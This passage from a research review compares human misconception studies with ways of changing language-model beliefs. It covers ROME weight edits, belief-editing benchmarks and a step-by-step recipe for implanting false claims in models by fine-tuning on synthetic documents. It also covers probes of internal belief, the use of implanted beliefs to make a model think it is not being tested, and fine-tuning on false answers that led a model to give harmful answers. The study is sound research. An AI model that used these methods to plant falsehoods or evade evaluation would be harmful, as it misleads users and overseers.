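The aims also differ, since Clement wants students to extend the idea of springiness from springs to tables, walls and desks, whereas Sun and colleagues wanted to stop a claim from spreading. Their results are more relevant to the case of the students who decided that atoms are alive, because those students also applied something they had learned where it didn't belong.

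Sun and colleagues also didn't test whether the models accepted the claims. The banana text presents its claim as an example of the nonsense in a friend's book, so a model could learn the text perfectly and still expect bananas to be yellow. The experiment therefore doesn't test the prediction that intermediate cases make a correct idea easier to learn.

Sun and colleagues also reduced priming without adding intermediate steps to the text. After training, they undid the largest 8% of the weight changes. Priming fell by a median of 96% in PaLM-2, about 70% in Gemma-2b and about 50% in Llama-7b, while the models largely kept what they had learned from the texts. A drop in priming therefore doesn't show that a model has followed a chain of reasoning.

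A closer test would start with a misconception that a model actually holds. Researchers could train one copy of the model on a chain of cases in order, a second on the same cases in random order, and a third on equally many unconnected examples of the correct principle, as in the textbook passage. They would then test each copy on the original problem, on new cases where the principle applies, and on cases where it doesn't. Order could well matter, since Brown and Young's maze agents sometimes learned different preferences when the stages of their training were reversed. But if the first two copies did equally well and both beat the third, the benefit could be explained by the choice of examples, without supposing that the model had reasoned from each case to the next.

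## Benchmarks of direct edits to a model's weights

Sun and colleagues chose the text a model trained on and let the training program adjust the weights. In model editing, researchers instead calculate a change to the weights that is meant to alter one piece of knowledge without affecting the rest, which no teacher can do to a student. Model editing would be a good way to correct a concept if the change carried over to everything the concept affects.

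Most tests of direct weight edits used models released between 2019 and 2023, which are very weak by the standards of late 2026. Their absolute scores are now only of historical interest, but the differences in scores between kinds of question are more informative.

### How an edit works

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a widely used method. It treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle".

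They first looked for where GPT-2 XL retrieves such facts. They added random noise to the model's representation of the subject, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. They then repeated the noisy run, restoring one activation at a time to its original value. Restoring one in a middle layer, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

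Each layer of the model contains a feed-forward block, whose last step multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, W. ROME treats W as a store of keys and values. The key k is the list that goes in and identifies the subject, and the value Wk is the list that comes out and carries what the model recalls about it. An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris has three steps:

1. Run the model on 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the lists that reach W. This gives the key, k<sub>*</sub>.
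2. Search for an output, v<sub>*</sub>, that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris". The search penalises changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the subject stays the same kind of thing.
3. Replace W with a new matrix, Ŵ, that returns v<sub>*</sub> for k<sub>*</sub>:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

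Here Λ is the difference between the new value and the old one, scaled so that Ŵk<sub>*</sub> equals v<sub>*</sub> exactly. C is a matrix that records how keys usually vary, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text, and T turns a column of numbers into a row. For any other key k, the formula implies that the output changes by

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = \frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

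The fraction is 1 for the edited key and close to 0 for a very different key. If it is 0.2 for another tower's key, that tower receives a fifth of the change. How far an edit spreads therefore depends on how similar the keys are. The calculation does not represent what follows from the tower being in Paris, such as which country it is in.

After ROME edits on Meng and colleagues' own test set of false facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the original in 100% of cases and in 96.4% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing and 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that each edit works in only one direction. Changing the city the model gives for the Space Needle does not change the landmark it gives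 for Seattle. Changing that takes a second edit.

### Whether the consequences change too

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested how editing one fact in a model affects related facts. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains recent facts and false versions of older ones. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows ROME's average scores on GPT-2 for four of the six tests.

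| What the test checks | Example after the edit | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | 26.5% |
| Facts about the new object | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 37.9% |
| Facts that lead to the subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 37.7% |
| Other facts about the subject | Who is Prince's mother? | 37.6% |

One of the other two tests refers to the subject by another name, and models did well on it. The other checks whether the model still lists Prince's existing siblings. Average accuracy on the benchmark ranged from 38% to 66% across all the models and editing methods.

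Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked, and only questions the model could answer before the edit. The last row of the table therefore means that GPT-2 lost most of the other facts it had known about the subject. ROME's design may explain this loss. Its key identifies Prince but not the question about him, so a question about his mother also retrieves the new value.

The models did better when the researchers left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On a Llama model with 7 billion weights, this scored 29 points higher than ROME. The model could evidently work out many of the new fact's consequences, but the edit did not lead it to do so.

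Edits to well-known subjects did worst on questions about logical consequences. With ROME on the model GPT-J, accuracy on these questions was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects but 5.5% for popular ones. This fits the prediction that many connections make a belief harder to revise, although the comparison did not control for the models' confidence. In a sample of ROME's failures, however, models gave the old answer only 20% to 27% of the time. Otherwise they gave a different wrong answer, produced unrelated text, or wrote something like "unknown".

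### Moving a thing to another category

Categories allow a cleaner test because belonging to a category implies many properties at once. *TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) uses 976 edits that each move a subject to a new category, such as making a cobra a kind of dog, and mention only the category. Multiple-choice questions then test whether the edited model, Llama-2 7B, also gives the subject the properties of its new category, such as barking.

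| | Unedited | Fine-tuning | ROME | Stated in the prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the new category | 3% | 98% | 78% | 100% | – |
| Right about properties that should change | 14% | 23% | 43% | 47% | 86% |
| Right about properties that should stay | 78% | 73% | 76% | 91% | 91% |

Random guessing would score about 25%, so fine-tuning taught the model to call a cobra a dog and almost nothing else. ROME did better, but the model still got most of the changed properties wrong.

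The 19 participants answered questions after reading "Imagine a cobra was a kind of dog", but their beliefs about cobras did not change. Their 86% is therefore best compared with the 47% that the model scored when it read a similar sentence, so part of the gap between people and the edited model comes from weak reasoning in an old, small model. ROME may also have been at a disadvantage because its search for a new value penalises changes to completions of "cobra is a", which is very nearly the belief that these edits were supposed to change.

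### Changing the definition of a concept

*Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) tests concept revision most directly. Its benchmark, ConceptEdit, has 452 concepts and 8,767 instances of them, taken from DBpedia, a public hierarchy of categories. Each edit gives one concept the definition of another, such as giving "military person" the definition of "jockey".

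The main results use four measures:

- **Reliability** is how accurately the model predicts the words of the new definition.
- **Generalisation** is the same score when the request for a definition is worded differently.
- **Locality** is how often the model's definitions of unrelated concepts stay the same.
- **Instance change** is how often an example that the model used to place in the category drops out of it.

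The scores below are percentages for edits in which both concepts belong to the same broad class.

| Model and method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Instance change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, ROME | 86.47 | 49.68 | 84.86 | 23.01 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.20 | 83.01 | 70.14 | 14.16 |
| Llama-2 7B, ROME | 92.46 | 70.92 | 92.75 | 32.74 |
| Mistral 7B, ROME | 96.47 | 76.11 | 93.99 | 10.62 |
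| Llama-2 7B, fine-tuning | 100.00 | 89.60 | 84.53 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2 7B, definition in the prompt | 89.20 | 87.38 | 76.92 | 3.76 |

After a typical edit, a model asked to define "military person" would describe a jockey, but it would classify people as it did before the edit. For example, it would still say that the American general Earle Wheeler, one of the category's listed instances, is a military person, although nothing about him fits the new definition.

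Fine-tuning produced the largest gap between changes in a model's definitions and changes in its answers about instances. Wang and colleagues also asked Llama-2 to define the concepts in its own words and had GPT-4 judge the definitions. The fine-tuned model gave something close to the new definition for 366 of the 452 concepts, but its instance-change score was only 0.66%, a net change in three of 452 answers.

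ROME's higher score for instance change is not clear evidence of a revised concept. With ROME, Llama-2 wrote the new definition for only 202 concepts, far fewer than after fine-tuning, but changed its answers about instances much more often. That would be odd if it were applying the new definition. An edit that disrupted the model's response to the words "military person" could also change a yes to a no. Instance change only measures whether the model stops counting old members as instances of the concept. A better test would also check whether it now counts jockeys as military people.

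Wang and colleagues suggest that definitions and membership may depend on different parts of the network. When they traced a few concepts such as "publisher" and "school" through Llama-2, the link between an instance and its concept relied heavily on early-layer attention, the mechanism that passes information between words. ROME instead changes a feed-forward block, which could explain the split, but a few concepts are limited evidence.

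### Many edits, and newer models

Wang and colleagues restored the original model after each edit, but a developer would want corrections to accumulate. In *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) made ROME edits to Llama-2 7B one after another. With factual edits, the model's general abilities held up fairly well for about 50 edits and declined noticeably after 100. Conceptual edits worked less well and did damage sooner. After 100 of them, the model reproduced the new definitions with only 28% accuracy and answered fewer than 1% of general-knowledge questions correctly. After 200, its accuracy on the definitions was 10%, and it answered none of the general-knowledge questions correctly.

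They attribute the damage to the edited matrix's condition number, which is the ratio of the most to the least it can stretch an input. As edits accumulate, this ratio grows, and each new edit can disturb the stored keys and values more than the last. Limiting the largest stretches in the combined update raised accuracy on the new definitions after 200 conceptual edits from 10% to 36%, which is still poor.

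Ma and colleagues conclude that conceptual knowledge is harder to edit because it is more abstract. Length may also matter, since a definition in ConceptEdit averages about 13 words or word pieces, while the answer to a factual question is often a single name. A fair comparison would use definitions and answers of similar length.

These difficulties persist in work on newer models. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that a repaired version of ROME avoids sudden collapse but still slowly loses performance as edits accumulate. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) edited Llama 3 models at different levels of a hierarchy of knowledge. For edits at the intermediate level, the model with 8 billion weights scored 21% on biology questions like those in its training examples, whether it had one example or 10,000. In physics, its accuracy on less similar questions fell from 63% to 24% as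 the number of examples increased. The scores on the similar questions move in steps of 1/24, so those tests were probably small.

Researchers were still using ConceptEdit in 2026, for instance in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026). *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to models that process images. One of its tests checks whether a model that has learned to recognise a concept in pictures can describe what it looks like without being shown a picture. Others check whether the model recognises new pictures of the concept and can combine that recognition with facts about it.

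### What should a model believe after an edit?

All these benchmarks rely on someone knowing what the edited model should answer. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that the right answer is often unclear. They say that model editing is belief revision, and that an edit can't be judged correct until researchers have specified what a rational agent would believe after learning the new fact.

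Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Which of these the model should believe depends on its earlier beliefs and on how reliable the source is, but an edit usually consists of only a prompt and a new answer. A language model also may not have one set of beliefs to revise, since it learned from the writing of many people who disagree.

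The jockey example has the same problem. If "military person" now means "jockey", the model should no longer put General Wheeler in that category. If the model has instead learned that all soldiers ride in horse races, it should keep him in the category and infer that he rides in them too. ConceptEdit counts only the first response as correct, although the edit is consistent with both interpretations.

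Hase and colleagues therefore built a small artificial setting in which the right answer can be calculated. They used Wikidata, a public database, to generate sentences about people and places in which some facts depend on others in known ways. For example, where someone studied affects the probability of each occupation. They trained a language model with 83 million weights on these sentences and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data to serve as the rational agent.

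The Bayesian model works by counting. If n<sub>o</sub> sentences give o as a person's school, then the probability of that school is

$$P(o) = \frac{1 + n_o}{\sum_{o'} (1 + n_{o'})}$$

where the sum runs over all the possible schools. For the person's occupation j, it averages over schools:

$$P(j) = \sum_{o} P(j \mid o)\,P(o)$$

An edit counts as a stated amount of new evidence, such as 1,000 extra sentences. Suppose, in a made-up example with only two schools, that ten sentences say Ann attended school A, where 10% of students become politicians, compared with 70% at school B. The probability that Ann is a politician is 15%. After an edit equivalent to 1,000 sentences saying she attended B, it should rise to about 69%. A model that accepts the new school but leaves the probability at 15% has not revised its beliefs rationally, even though the edit doesn't logically imply that Ann is a politician.

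The language model failed in this way after Hase and colleagues edited it by fine-tuning, restricted to a small update similar in form to ROME's. When an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, the model always gave the edited fact correctly but answered only 1% of the dependent questions correctly. The average gap between its probabilities and the Bayesian ones on those questions rose from 0.34 to 0.59.

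The result is weak evidence of how a capable model would respond, because the small model often broke basic rules of probability even before the edits. For example, it gave a statement and its negation probabilities that did not add up to 1. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better. The experiment is mainly valuable for its method, which gives an exact standard for consequences that are likely but not certain.

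### Replies from editing researchers

Some editing research addresses parts of this critique, though not always in direct reply to it. One approach is to test edits whose consequences are obvious. Powell and colleagues found that people agreed with the expected answers in about 87% of cases, so the model's low scores can't be due mainly to uncertainty about what ought to follow. Such uncertainty also can't be the main reason that facts disappeared in RippleEdits, because a rational agent that learned Prince had another sibling would not forget who his mother is, whatever else it concluded.

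Powell and colleagues were also responding to earlier critics, who thought there were too many facts to edit one at a time. They take ROME's above-chance scores as evidence that consistent editing is possible in principle. Hase and colleagues want the research to continue too, because developers need some way to control what models believe.

Another answer is to include the consequences in the edit. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to pass a change on to related facts. *CONKE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does something similar for common sense. It uses an automatic judge of plausibility to find statements that a model got wrong, then has GPT-4o turn each correction into a more general statement and then into new examples. Models edited with this extra material, including Llama 3, produced more plausible statements than models edited without it. These models also had more to learn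 from, so the gain may not come from the general statements in particular.

Both methods require something outside the edited model to work out what follows from the correction. This is practical for facts about siblings and capital cities, but harder for a concept such as harm, because nobody can list in advance all the consequences of correcting it.

### Comparison with Chi's levels of error

Chi expects a simple correction to fix a single false belief but not a flawed mental model or a category mistake. Results for factual edits fit this well. ROME can change a model's answer about which city a tower is in, but it does badly on RippleEdits, where many linked answers have to change together, as they do when a student gives up a flawed mental model.

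Category edits fit Chi's account less well, because Chi expects recategorizing something to be easy for a learner who already has the new category. Llama-2 presumably had the category "dog" and many of its properties, but after an edit changed a cobra's label to "dog", the model usually failed to apply those properties to the cobra.

ConceptEdit also allows a rough test of whether a concept is harder to change when its new definition is further from the old one. Some edits redefine a concept within its broad class, as when a military person becomes a jockey. Others use a definition from a different class, so that a military person becomes a place where people live. After fine-tuning, Llama-2 wrote the new definition for 366 concepts when the edit stayed within the class and 341 when it did not. With ROME, it did so for 202 and 169. Edits across classes succeeded less often, as Chi would expect,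 but the difference is small, and instance change showed no consistent difference. DBpedia's classes are also not Chi's basic categories, and no edit tested a move from substance to process.

Apart from the work on common sense, the benchmarks also mostly test edits that replace something true the model has learned with something false, the opposite of what a teacher tries to do. Hase and colleagues cite earlier evidence that planting a falsehood in a model is easier than correcting a mistake, so these scores may overstate how well the same edits would remove a real misconception.

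## Experiments that replace a belief by training on documents

An edit made with a method such as ROME changes a model's answer about one subject but leaves many related answers unchanged or wrong. Synthetic document fine-tuning includes the related answers in the training data. Researchers use one language model to write thousands of documents that treat a chosen claim as true, then fine-tune another model on them.

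A group at Anthropic described the method in April 2025. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) later used it to implant 24 false claims, including one that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tested whether a model would merely repeat such a claim or treat it like the rest of its knowledge. They measured belief depth, which is how far a model uses the claim in related tasks, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally as it represents true statements.

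### From one claim to 40,000 documents

The method has five steps:

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. In the cake world, professional bakers preheat their ovens to 450°F, use frozen butter and add a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract.
2. Ask a language model for kinds of document that could mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, then for specific ideas of each kind, and then for the full documents.
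3. Ask a model to criticise and revise each document.
4. Put a short marker at the start of each document, and mix the 40,000 documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
5. Fine-tune the target model to predict this text word by word, as in pretraining, but don't train it to produce the marker.

The documents average about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the set for each claim totals about 20 million tokens. Generating each set cost roughly $80.

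The marker and the web pages reduced the model's tendency to bring up the claim in conversations that had little to do with it, a side effect of training similar to Sun and colleagues' models describing sand as vermilion. The model still did this somewhat more often than before training.

Hase and colleagues pointed out that in model editing, a bare claim leaves its consequences open. For example, the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law doesn't settle whether a year would still last as long. The long description can settle such questions in advance, so that the documents agree on them.

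### The claims and the rival methods

Slocum and colleagues sorted the claims into four classes by how plausible they should seem to the model.

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | The US tariffs announced in April 2025 never took effect |
| False versions of earlier events | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022 |
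| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete repairs its own cracks by absorbing methane |
| Blatant falsehoods | 9 | Cakes bake best at 450°F; gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The researchers compared synthetic documents with two other methods, prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) that were as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective one. AlphaEdit builds on ROME and makes many edits at once. It changes a weight matrix W to W + Δ, and restricts Δ so that Δk is about zero for the keys k in a large sample of Wikipedia text, which should protect other knowledge. AlphaEdit needs short statements, so the researchers split each description into single-sentence claims. In the main experiments, they implanted one claim at a time in Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights.

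### Does the model use the claim?

Three tests set tasks that depend on the claim without asking about it directly. In the cake example, the model might be asked to write code for a smart oven, recommend safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The last takes several steps of reasoning, including that hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth. It left out unclear answers, so each score is a share of the clear answers only.

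Models trained on documents and models given a prompt both used most of the implanted claims in all three kinds of task, although less reliably when the claims were blatantly false. Some claims affected answers to distantly related questions. For example, a model implanted with the inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The training documents looked nothing like requests for code or budgets, so the trained models had learned more than a sentence to repeat. These models also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean after training only on English documents.

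AlphaEdit did poorly on all three tests, and making more edits per claim did not help. This fits the benchmark results for ROME, but the comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it works by replacing one short phrase with another. Slocum and colleagues found that a short edit lost the context that connected it to the other edits, while a longer one attached the new answer to the sentence's full wording instead of its subject.

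### Does the claim survive a challenge?

Prompting and document training produced different results when the researchers challenged the models. In one test, they told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The prompted model then correctly said that Kansas voters had defeated the abortion amendment, but the model trained on documents still said that it had passed by 52% to 48%.

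In another test, a second language model argued against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents mostly kept it and defended it with details from the invented world. When the researchers pointed out contradicting facts, these models often replied that the matter required a nuanced understanding and kept both the claim and the facts. Chinn and Brewer would call this reinterpreting the data.

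Blatantly false beliefs were less robust. The model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Physics students do something similar when they apply a formula in an exam and reason differently outside it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that beliefs implanted this way may depend on context or amount to role-play, and the gravity model's belief did depend on context.

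Longer reasoning made almost no difference to implanted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, then had it think for up to about 1,200 tokens and urged it to look for contradictions. It switched from one answer to the other in at most 10% of cases. In one response about cakes, it noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on the implanted 450°F. They suggest that training in reasoning may not reward models for questioning what they firmly believe. In tests of models with up to 72 billion weights, larger models accepted the claims at least as readily as smaller ones, but all these models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026.

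Belief in the implanted claims did fall substantially when a simulated web search returned a full account of the truth. However, a search result that supported the false claims moved the original model, which had not been trained on them, about as far toward believing them. The trained model may simply have followed whatever authoritative text was in front of it. If so, the evidence changed its answer for one conversation, and the result shows little about what it believes.

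### What probes find in the activations

A model could defend a claim at length while representing it as false. To look for this, Slocum and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that they trained on a model's activations. If h is the list of activations at the end of a statement, the probe calculates

$$P(\text{true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where training chooses the weights w and the constant b. The weights pick out a direction in the space of activations, and the further h lies along it, the more probable the probe makes "true".

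The researchers trained their standard probes on 200 true and false statements about which category something belongs to, such as whether a named company is a company or a plant. They then applied the probes to statements about the implanted claims. They counted the model as believing a claim only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the corresponding true statement as false. Most claims outside the blatant class met this test.

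Prompted models passed the same test, even though they dropped the claims as soon as someone told them to think for themselves, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems. A standard probe may only detect what a model would currently assert. When the researchers added the instruction to distrust recent training, the probe's readings fell more for prompted models than for those trained on documents, which matched the change in the models' answers.

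The adversarial probes were a stricter test. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 claims that they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics, with the correct labels, and tested it on the one left out, so the probe could learn a direction that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. The probes distinguished most of the implanted false claims from real knowledge, but failed on all five claims about events after the model's training data ended and on three of the five about earlier events.

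A successful probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim, because it may detect some other trace of the training. The implanted true claims help rule this out because they came from the same kind of documents. When the researchers left these claims out of the probe's training, it caught more of the falsehoods. Even with them included, one part of the probe responded to how normal or expected a statement was, and the synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than web pages do. Another part responded to hypothetical scenarios, which hints more at disbelief because it could mean that the model stored some falsehoods partly as "what if" stories.

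*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) reports that models trained on documents about a single false fact also got worse at telling real things from invented ones. Training one model on thousands of facts largely avoided this problem.

### Which claims and documents worked best

Sun and colleagues' work on priming left open whether a claim's prior plausibility predicts how well training implants it. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that it does. Before training, they gave the model two-choice questions about each claim and recorded the probability it assigned to the false option. For most measures of belief after training, a curve fitted to these probabilities accounted for about 60% of the variation among the 24 claims (r² near 0.6). The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted much less.

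Part of this relationship comes from how belief is measured. The measures record what the model says after training, not how much it has changed, so a claim it already half accepted will score well even if training changes little. Before training, the model favoured many of the false claims about recent events, apparently because the real events were surprising. The number of documents each claim needed is better evidence. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. The more plausible claims scored well by 10,000, while the blatant falsehoods kept gaining from more.

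Blatant falsehoods also contradict knowledge that bears on many other things, so their fragility fits the prediction that well-connected beliefs resist change. But the model was presumably also very confident of that knowledge, which could explain the fragility too, and the experiment did not separate the two explanations.

Variety had a clearer effect. The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the same description. Variety hardly affected answers to direct questions, but more varied documents made the model much more likely to use the claim in related tasks. The finding agrees with diSessa's view that students need practice in many contexts, and with KReC's emphasis on connections. A developer who tests only direct questions could therefore mistake a memorised paraphrase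 for a changed belief.

Documents written in a particular form, such as a report or an article, worked better than plain expository text with the same number of tokens. Consistency with the description and direct support for the claim mattered more than realism. The original model rated most of the documents as obviously machine-written but still learned from them.

The prediction that credible sources would strengthen belief failed. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were real and well known, invented but believable, or absent, and belief was about the same in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but this also made the documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain.

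Models may differ less from people here than this suggests. Butterfuss and Kendeou expect sources to matter mainly when readers have a reason to notice them, such as a conflict, and these documents all agreed. Slocum and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models did seem to learn to trust more reliable sources. A more demanding test would train a model on two sets of documents that contradict each other, with only one set coming from a credible source.

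### Telling the model that the documents are false

Slocum and colleagues also trained models on documents that opened with a warning. The plainest warning stated that the document was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer one summarised the invented world and pointed out which parts were untrue. A third introduced the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

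The warnings lowered belief in the blatant falsehoods but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. When asked whether a document with such a warning was trustworthy, the models noticed the warning and said it was not, but they did not use this ability during training.

Training rewards the model for making the words of each document more probable. The model could do this by learning "after a warning like this, the text will say 450°F", or by learning "cakes bake at 450°F". Both would predict the documents equally well, so the data doesn't favor either, just as the agent in CoinRun could earn the same reward in training by pursuing the coin or the wall. For most claims, the models evidently learned something closer to the claim itself. For blatant falsehoods, which everything else in the weights contradicts, learning only what the documents would say may have been easier.

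Training blocked the belief altogether only when it combined the chat format with an instruction to pretend. The researchers trained the model on chats that began with a system prompt describing the invented world, saying that it was false, and telling the model to pretend it was true when talking to the user. When they removed the system prompt at test time, the model no longer gave the false answers. Chats that contained only a warning, with no instruction to pretend, gave the same results as documents with a warning. Putting an instruction to pretend at the top of documents lowered belief in some tests but did not prevent it for every class of claim.

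Slocum and colleagues think that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. Another possibility is that the instruction left the model little to learn. Training changes the weights in proportion to how badly the model predicts the text, and a model told to pretend that cakes bake at 450°F can already predict most of what it is about to say. Suppose it gives "450" a probability of 1 in 100 without the instruction and 9 in 10 with it. The error, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, drops from 4.6 to 0.1. This can't fully explain the result, because the longer warning also revealed much of the content and the model still adopted most of the claims.

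### How far these warnings resemble refutation texts

The documents were not refutation texts, so the experiments do not support the conclusion that refutation often helps people but fails on language models.

The warnings in Slocum and colleagues' documents state the error and label it false, but the documents then support the error for about 500 tokens without explaining the correct view. In KReC's terms, the warning connects the claim to the idea "false", while the rest of the document connects it to ovens, crusts and safety rules. The document doesn't connect the correct temperature, 350°F, to anything. A person who read thousands of articles like this might well believe them despite the warnings.

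Readers of refutation texts also usually hold the misconception already, whereas the model knew the right temperature before it was trained on documents meant to dislodge it. The closest human comparison is therefore a familiarity backfire in readers who never held the misconception, and there is little evidence that this happens. But repeating a falsehood did mislead language models that started with the right answer, at least when the documents repeated it a great many times and denied it only briefly.

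*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes a method closer to a refutation text. It recommends fine-tuning models on data in which false claims make up 5% to 10% of the tokens, with each claim marked as false and paired with correct information. A trial would still have to compare this with training on the correct information alone to show that naming the error helps.

### Correcting a false belief may be a different task

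Researchers often have good reason to implant false beliefs in a model. For example, a model that wrongly believes it is not being tested may reveal how it would behave in real use. But an overseer, like a teacher, usually wants to replace a false belief with a true one, and a method that can implant false beliefs won't necessarily correct them.

Correcting a false belief could be easier than implanting one. The truth fits with more of what the model has read, so a document that explains it can draw on a lot of existing knowledge. But a model with a firm misconception gives the truth a low probability, perhaps as low as Llama gives the claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F. Slocum and colleagues found that claims with a low prior probability were the hardest to implant. They also implanted 20 true claims, but these were controls for the probes and didn't correct anything the model had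 got wrong, so they don't show whether correction is easier.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, come closer to testing a correction, although they had to create the errors first. They trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and tested them with a game played on a board of eight city cards. The model can't see the board. It answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a country's capital is one of four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the answers, and one wrong answer doesn't change which card it picks.

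After heavy training on the falsehoods, eight models preferred the false capital in 96% to 100% of direct comparisons. But in the game, where a decision depended on the answer, the false capital was rarely picked, only 2 to 14 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements. This resembles what Slocum and colleagues saw with repeated paraphrases, and Tian and Rizoiu's training statements were also short and uniform.

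They then tried to repair one model by training it on the true statements. In three runs, it again preferred the true capital in at least 96% of comparisons, but it picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had never been trained on the false statements picked the right card 88.4% of the time after the same correction.

The old falsehood did not explain these choices, since the game landed on the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. The model was now answering yes-or-no questions nearly at random, saying "true" to about half of them whether or not that was correct. Further training on text that merely left out the falsehoods harmed the game much less, but it did not remove the false answers. The failure also depended on how the falsehoods had been introduced. When Tian and Rizoiu had added the false statements without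 removing the true ones, the corrected model still won 82.7% of its games, down from 88.8% before the correction.

A developer should therefore test a correction on decisions as well as on direct questions. One model and a list of capitals are too little evidence to conclude much more. The same correction also made Llama and Gemma models play worse even though they had never seen the falsehoods, so this kind of repetitive training may cause some of the problem. Varied documents that explain the truth might do better, but neither group of researchers tried using them to undo an error.

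A shallow correction might also have side effects. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false answers with no harmful content, and the model began to give harmful or otherwise worrying answers to unrelated questions. In mathematics, the share of such answers rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more obviously wrong.

They then compared two ways of teaching the same false outcome for 12 news events and other facts. They produced one set of training answers by instructing a model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a coherent world in which the falsehood was true. They removed these instructions before training, so the model saw only questions and answers. Afterwards they measured how much belief in the truth had survived, using a probe:

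$$\text{surviving belief} = \frac{\text{mean score of true statements} - \text{mean score of false statements}}{\text{standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts}}$$

All the models stated the falsehood, but they differed in how far the probe still ranked the truth above it. With the instructed answers, the more belief in the truth remained, the more worrying the model's other answers were. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions, after excluding a claim about Pluto that did not fit the pattern. The coherent world produced deeper belief in the falsehood, and fewer worrying answers for 11 of the 12 facts.

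If the gap between what a model says and what it represents as true is what matters, then training a model to recite a correct answer that it still represents as false could cause the same trouble. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that any update that contradicts a model's prior knowledge looks false to the model. The worry is reasonable, but their experiments don't test it because they trained only on claims that were actually false. They also trained on questions and answers rather than synthetic documents.

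### Teaching models a student's mistakes in algebra

In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how models acquire misconceptions in algebra, which are broader than a single fact such as the temperature of an oven. They wanted to build simulated students and tutors. Like Slocum and colleagues, they began with models that had the right answer and taught them the wrong one.

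They wrote a program that generates linear equations of 16 types, with worked solutions that are either correct or follow one of about 20 documented student errors. One common error is to multiply only the first term in a bracket:

| | Correct | With the misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | 2(x + 4) = 16 | 2(x + 4) = 16 |
| Remove the bracket | 2x + 8 = 16 | 2x + 4 = 16 |
| Subtract | 2x = 8 | 2x = 12 |
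| Divide by 2 | x = 4 | x = 6 |

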